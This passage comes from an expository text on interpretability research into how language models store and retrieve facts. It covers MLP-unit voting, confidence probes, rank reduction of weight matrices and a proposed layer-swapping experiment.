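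MLP units can also indicate which answer is true. Liu and colleagues let the top 0.1% of units vote in place of attention heads, using the same datasets and 30 selection questions as NoVo. These units beat head norms on average in all seven models, for example by 70.3% to 63.3% in Qwen3-4B. On TruthfulQA alone, head norms did slightly better in Qwen3-4B and clearly better in Llama-2-13B-Chat (76.6% against 70.4%).

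In key-value terms, these votes depend on the activations k_i, not on the contents of the columns v_i. Liu and colleagues converted the columns of the best units into word scores and found no obvious link to truth among the top words. One column can't store the answers to thousands of unrelated questions, so a unit that helps pick the right answers more likely responds to a signal computed by earlier layers. The signal is also relative to the question. On PIQA, the best unit's activations for true and false answers overlapped heavily across questions, but within a question the true answer usually had the higher activation.

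Signals about confidence seem to depend on much the same components as the answer. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked eight models each question 32 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the last layer's activations at the end of the question. It then traced how individual activations affected both the answer's probability and the probe's confidence, zeroing the subject's embeddings instead of adding noise to them.

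If the same components produce both accuracy and confidence, restoring an activation should bring back the same fraction of each. Suppose corruption lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.1 and the probe's confidence from 0.8 to 0.2. An activation that restores half of the lost probability, raising it to 0.5, should also restore half of the lost confidence, raising it to 0.5 as well. Teplica and colleagues also zeroed attention and MLP layers, singly and in random groups, and used regression to estimate each layer's share of the damage. Across five datasets, accuracy and confidence largely responded to the same interventions.

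One exception was a question about who owns Google Street View, where restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's confidence but made the correct answer, "Google", less likely. The general overlap doesn't show that the shared layers store the fact, because we would also expect it if both signals only depended on recognizing the subject.

### Removing part of a weight matrix

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth Is in There*, changed the weights by taking something out. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple matrices, which singular value decomposition orders from the largest contribution to the smallest:

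W = Σ_i σ_i u_i w_iᵀ, with σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ …

Layer-selective rank reduction keeps the first terms of one weight matrix's singular value decomposition and deletes the rest. Some models answered more factual questions correctly after this change, without retraining. The matrix was chosen by search and was often in a late MLP layer.

The deletion adds no facts, so the model probably already had many of the associations it needed for the new correct answers. The deleted terms may have favoured wrong answers or common words over the correct ones. As with the attention heads whose removal raised accuracy, it is unclear where the correct associations are stored. They could be in the remaining terms or in another layer.

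### What would show storage

Erasing a fact tells us more about where it is stored than overwriting it, because a new answer can outweigh the old one without removing it. Suppose a researcher changes one layer and the model no longer names Columbia as the capital of South Carolina. If that layer stored the fact, the model should also fail on paraphrases and multiple-choice versions of the question, but still answer correctly about South Carolina's other properties and the capitals of other states. Equally large changes to other layers should impair recall of the capital less. If the model names Columbia again after brief training on unrelated facts, the edit probably blocked access to the association without erasing it.

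A more direct test would exchange weights between two models that learned different facts. Start with two copies of one model and continue training them on the same text in the same order. The only difference is that one copy reads that the capital of Vell, the invented country from earlier, is Tor, and the other reads that it is Lum. Then move one layer's weights from the second copy into the first and ask for the capital. If no other layer compensates, the possible results are:

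| What the layer does | Remove it from the first copy | Replace it with the second copy's layer |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the capital | The model no longer answers "Tor" | The model answers "Lum" |
| Selects or carries the capital | The model no longer answers "Tor" | The model still answers "Tor" |
| Neither | The model still answers "Tor" | The model still answers "Tor" |

Removal has the same effect in the first two rows, so only the exchange distinguishes them. The exchange reverses the experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues, who kept the MLP and changed the facts around it.

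In practice, the association may be spread over several layers, and exchanging a single layer would then shift the probabilities only part of the way from "Tor" to "Lum". The researcher would need to exchange groups of layers too, and check that random groups of the same size have less effect. A model may also store facts it learns late in training in different places from those it learned early, so the researcher should repeat the experiment with copies that diverge at different points in training.
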